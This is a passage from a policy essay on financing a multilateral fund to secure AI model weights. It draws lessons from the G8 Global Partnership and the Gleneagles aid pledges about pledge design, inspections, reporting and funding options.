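### The sharing key and the pledge

The "10 plus 10" formula didn't set how the other donors would split their $10 billion, and they pledged about $7 billion. Fixed percentages worked better for NATO's shared pipelines, so the official should settle each donor's percentage before the total. National income is the easiest basis to defend for those percentages. Using it would be hard to justify if taxpayers everywhere were subsidising American companies, but this is much less of a problem if the fund doesn't pay for the leading developers.

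The largest state's contribution should also depend on what the others contribute. The American half in 2002 did not. The largest state could add a dollar of new money for every dollar the others had paid in, rather than pledged. A finance ministry in Tokyo or Rome could then argue that each dollar it paid bought two dollars of security. If partners paid slowly, though, the largest donor's money would be delayed as well.

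Each donor should pledge a fixed sum in its own currency, without the words "up to", and state how much it will pay each year. Valery Biryukov of the Russian foreign ministry, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Kananaskis at Five* (2007), complained that smaller donors did not pay regularly, so that aid arrived "in unpredictable ways". The G8's *Global Partnership Review* (2007) also called predictable payment essential. The fund could exempt recipients and very small donors from this rule.

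It probably won't be possible to make the pledges legally binding. Before the 2005 summit, Britain proposed an International Finance Facility that would have borrowed against donors' future aid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Africa, the G8, and the Blair Initiative*, the Bush administration objected that this would unconstitutionally commit future Congresses to spending, and the G8 dropped the idea. A published yearly schedule is weaker than a binding pledge, but it would reveal a missed payment within a year instead of at the end of the decade.

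The first round should be small. Several governments told the G8 in 2004 that their parliaments would not approve larger pledges until existing projects had moved forward and spent their money.

### Legal terms

Negotiating separate treaties with Russia delayed one donor after another. It would be better to write one agreement on tax, customs, liability and access first, and then open the fund only to states that have signed it, so that donors negotiate together and only once.

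That negotiation could be slow, as it was for the multilateral agreement on nuclear clean-up in Russia. Several donors then modelled their own treaties on that agreement, but they still disagreed about its liability terms. In 2004 some G8 members thought those terms could settle the dispute over plutonium, and others did not.

Liability would be just as awkward for weight security. If a contractor installs a faulty access system and someone steals the weights, the harm might appear years later and in any country, and courts would struggle to trace it to the contractor. Contractors are more likely to face ordinary claims, such as that their work shut down a data centre in the middle of a training run. The fund could insure contractors against interruptions up to a fixed amount and ask the recipient to accept the remaining risk, though some recipients would refuse.

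Small donors could still contribute to a larger donor's projects, at the risk of sharing its delays. The G8 found that this arrangement cut management costs and let countries with limited resources take part in substantial work.

### Inspectors at secret sites

In 2005 the G8 said access was "working smoothly in many cases", though problems remained. G8 officials asked Russia to admit, wherever possible, donors that had paid into projects led by another donor. Russia never extended this access to its most secret work. By 2007 it had allowed no foreigners into its military biological sites, and the American-built store at Mayak had shown the risk of finishing a building before agreeing on inspections.

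Inspection is harder to arrange for AI because any visitor could try to steal the weights. If ten donors each have the right to visit, the site has ten more groups of outsiders to watch. One vetted team could inspect on behalf of all ten. It would test the locks, the staff checks and the networks, partly by trying to break in, and would never need to see the weights. The fund would agree on the inspection rules before construction starts and hold back the last instalment until the site passes.

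Recipients would have good reason to suspect inspectors of spying, since most large donors run intelligence services that would like to know what is inside the facilities. Letting the recipient choose inspectors from an agreed list of countries might help, as long as the list is not so short that the recipient can choose only friendly countries.

### Reporting and duration

The G8 agreed in 2004 to publish its list of projects, and the fund should copy that list's separate columns for money committed and money spent. The 2006 list shows that Canada's commitment for scrapping twelve submarines stayed at C$120 million from one year to the next, but its payments rose from C$10.7 million to C$38.7 million, so a reader who saw only the commitments would have seen no progress.

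The recipient should report as well. By the Arms Control Association's count, donors had contributed about $2.1 billion to destroying Russia's chemical weapons by 2007, while Russian officials said Russia had received between $300 million and $400 million. The totals differed mainly because donors paid their own contractors, whose work did not pass through Russian ministries. If both sides had signed the same form for each delivery, their totals could not have differed so much.

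The fund should not publish the names of sites awaiting security upgrades, since that list would be very useful to a thief. It could publish each donor's yearly payments and the type of work funded, and give the site names only to an auditor. Outsiders would then be unable to check individual projects, as they could with the partnership's annexes.

Ten years is too long for a field that changes this quickly, and an open-ended fund has no deadline. Five years would suit, if they are counted from the day the legal agreement takes effect and not from the summit. The agreement should also specify who pays for guards in the sixth year. The United States had promised Russia a finished plant at Shchuch'ye, but in 2007 it handed Russia the main responsibility for the second half of construction, and the administration declined to ask Congress for more money.

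### A $1 billion fund over five years

This example applies the Global Partnership's rates to an invented fund. The target is $1 billion over five years, half from the largest state and half from the others. The largest state pledges its full $500 million. The others pledge $350 million, or 70% of their half, the same share they pledged for the partnership.

Donors other than the United States and Russia had paid about 11% of their pledges after three years. The Arms Control Association put spending by all donors after five years at about $7.9 billion. Subtracting $2 billion for Russia and about $4.35 billion for the United States leaves $1.55 billion, or 22% of what the others had pledged. By the end of the ten years, the others had probably paid between 48% and 77%.

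In the cautious case, the other donors take as long to get started as they did after 2002, so they have paid 22% of their pledges after five years. The largest state pays at 86% of an even pace, as the United States did through the spring of 2008. In the favourable case, the largest state pays evenly. The others move twice as fast as they did in Russia, because the fund lasts half as long, and have paid 77% of their pledges by the end.

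| Money in hand ($ million) | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: largest state | 86 | 172 | 430 |
| Cautious: others | 13 | 26 | 77 |
| **Cautious total** | **99** | **198** | **507** |
| Favourable: largest state | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Favourable: others | 26 | 58 | 270 |
| **Favourable total** | **126** | **258** | **770** |

The fund raises 51% of its target in the cautious case and 77% in the favourable one. If the largest state was already spending $100 million a year on the same work, which matches the American position in 2002, none of its contribution is new money. The fund then adds only what the others pay, which is $77 million in the cautious case and $270 million in the favourable one. Existing spending makes up the other 85% of the cautious total and 65% of the favourable one.

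Even that is generous in the cautious case, because the largest state is spending $14 million a year less than before. But without the fund, that state might have cut its budget anyway. If its cuts had been as deep as those President Bush proposed in 2001, $70 million of its money in the favourable case would be new, and the fund would have added $340 million.

The fund looks especially short of new money in its first two years. If securing one 100-megawatt data centre costs an extra $107 million, the invented figure used earlier, the new money received by the end of the second year would pay for between a quarter and a half of one. The fund would have more if the largest state kept up its existing work and added a new dollar for every dollar the others paid in. After five years, it would then have $154 million of new money in the cautious case and $540 million in the favourable one.

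### The Gleneagles aid pledge

Secret sites and a difficult recipient may have made the Global Partnership's record worse than usual. The same governments made a simpler promise, to increase aid to poor countries, at Gleneagles in Scotland in July 2005. The G8's *Muskoka Accountability Report* (2010) quotes the communiqué, which gave the total as an OECD estimate based partly on donors' commitments. The estimate was that yearly aid would rise by around $50 billion between 2004 and 2010. The rise for Africa was to be $25 billion.

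Whether the donors kept the promise depends on how one treats inflation and exchange rates, which the Gleneagles text did not mention. Aid rose by $49.3 billion, from $79.4 billion in 2004 to $128.7 billion in 2010, according to the OECD's *Net Official Development Assistance in 2010* (2011). Without adjusting for inflation or exchange rates, the donors came within 2% of the estimate. But the OECD announced a shortfall of at least $19 billion, which must allow for price changes and would mean the donors delivered about 62% of the estimated rise. Mungcal's *Donors Missed 2010 Aid Targets* (2011) reported that the OECD blamed the economic crisis for only a little over $1 billion of the gap.

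Africa did worse, receiving $11 billion of its $25 billion, or 44%. The campaign group ONE reported a higher figure for sub-Saharan Africa, finding that the G8 had delivered 61% of the promised increase, according to KFF's *ONE Report Examines G8 Follow Through On Development Assistance To Africa*.

Old money was a problem here too. *How much extra aid has been pledged during 2005?* estimated that less than $14 billion a year of the $50 billion was new, because donors had already announced the rest. Oxfam's estimate was about $16 billion. Debt relief also raised the early totals. It made up $19.2 billion of the $103.9 billion donors gave in 2006, and without it aid to sub-Saharan Africa did not grow that year, according to the IMF's *Scaling up aid* (2015).

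ONE criticised France, Germany and Italy for missing their targets and found that the United States, Japan and Canada had beaten relatively modest ones. France and Italy fell short on both these targets and their Global Partnership pledges, while Canada did fairly well on both. Japan was the exception, since it beat an easy target but was among the worst payers in the Global Partnership. A donor's past record is some guide to whether it will keep its next pledge, but the official should also consider how ambitious the earlier pledge was.

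The 62% is near the middle of the 48% to 77% range for the Global Partnership's other donors. In both cases, an official who expected partners to eventually pay about 60 cents of each dollar they pledged would have been roughly right. In a five-year fund, though, that money may arrive too late.

### How far the comparison holds

The weights most worth stealing belong to rich companies in rich countries, whereas Russia in the 1990s could not pay for its own guards. The objection therefore holds for those companies, and the remedy is a legal duty to protect their weights. It doesn't hold for a country that hosts a large data centre but has a weak security service, or for a small developer whose model is good enough to be dangerous. The official should count these cases before asking for $1 billion. There may be few of them, in which case $100 million might be enough.

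Security also costs money every year, whereas dismantling a submarine is a one-time expense. The partnership did have some recurring work. In 2007 the Arms Control Association wanted continuing training and maintenance at Russian nuclear sites that already had new locks and fences. But the partnership's donors did best with submarines, so its overall record probably overstates how well they would do with weight security.

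If governments launched a fund in 2027 and took three or four years to set up their programmes, as some did for Russia, they would start making substantial payments in 2030 or 2031, but RAND thinks a company could reach the third of RAND's security levels within a year. However, most of the donors' delay came from treaties, approvals and hiring, which don't depend on which model is the latest, so governments could do that work in advance. They could also spend the fund's money on buildings and staff checks, which stay useful for longer than chips, and leave developers to pay for the chips.

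The objection about rivals is the hardest to answer. Russia admitted foreigners because it wanted their money, and even then it kept them out of some sites. China and the United States do not need the money, and each has strong reasons to keep the other's inspectors out of its AI laboratories. A fund for willing countries would not reduce this risk. The two governments would have to deal with it outside the fund, perhaps by agreeing on standards that each enforces at home.

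The comparison is stronger in other respects. Poorer states that want data centres would need outside help, much as Russia did. Inspectors would again ask to see places that a government wanted to hide, and contractors would again ask who pays after an accident. Much of the money would come from the same finance ministries and pass through the same parliaments. Gleneagles involved no secret sites, and the donors still fell well short after inflation, so part of the shortfall comes from how governments pledge, not what the money is for.

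### Assessed dues, replenishment rounds and a levy

Governments could charge members dues instead of relying on pledges, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, does for its regular budget. Each state's share depends mainly on its national income, and a member that owes two years' dues normally loses its vote. This settles how costs are divided and puts some pressure on late payers. But it needs a treaty or an existing organisation, and members of such bodies tend to resist increases in their dues. Even the IAEA depends partly on voluntary contributions for nuclear security. Heyes, the former British programme director, wrote for the Arms Control Association that several partnership members paid into the agency's Nuclear Security Fund voluntarily, beyond their dues, and one official told him that tight budgets made these extra payments harder.

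The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria asks donors for new pledges every three years. The fund says it adopted these rounds, called replenishments, in 2005 to make its financing more stable and predictable, and that governments supply 94% of its money. Three-year rounds suit a fast-moving field like AI weight security, and each round sets a public target that can be compared with the result.

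The results have been mixed. The latest round had a target of $18 billion. Donors had pledged $11.34 billion by the end of the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, including $4.6 billion from the United States, according to Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*. The final total in February 2026 was $12.64 billion, according to the Global Fund's *Eighth Replenishment* page. That is 70% of the target, the same proportion that America's partners pledged toward their half of the $20 billion.

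Replenishment totals can also include money that donors have not firmly committed. The Global Fund (2010) list for 2011 to 2013 came to $11.7 billion, but $2.5 billion of that was a staff projection. That projection included $1.1 billion from governments that had not yet been able to pledge, from future increases and from new donors. Many pledges in the latest round still need legislative approval, as the Global Fund notes in its list. The European Commission missed the Johannesburg summit, saying that it could not legally make a multi-year pledge across two of its long-term budgets, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge*. An official could avoid this last problem by matching the rounds to the donors' budget periods.

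A poor funding round would do more harm to weight security than to most kinds of aid. A clinic that loses its funding for a year can reopen, but if a data centre loses its guards for a year, someone may copy the weights, and nobody can get them back. The fund would therefore need to hold at least a year's running costs in reserve before it started new sites.

The third option is a levy on developers. A charge of 0.1% on $200 billion a year of American data centre investment would raise $200 million a year, or $1 billion over five years, the full size of the illustrative fund. The companies that create the hazard would pay for it, and the revenue would recur, as the costs do.

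A levy would be hard to collect because it needs a national law in each country where the large developers operate. Most of this investment is in the United States, whose government has relied on voluntary agreements with the companies. Congress could also spend the revenue on other things, and companies might build elsewhere if the rate rose much above 0.1%. If a levy passed, it would suit guards and testing, which need steady money, and replenishment rounds could pay for buildings. Until then, the first round would have to pay for all of these.
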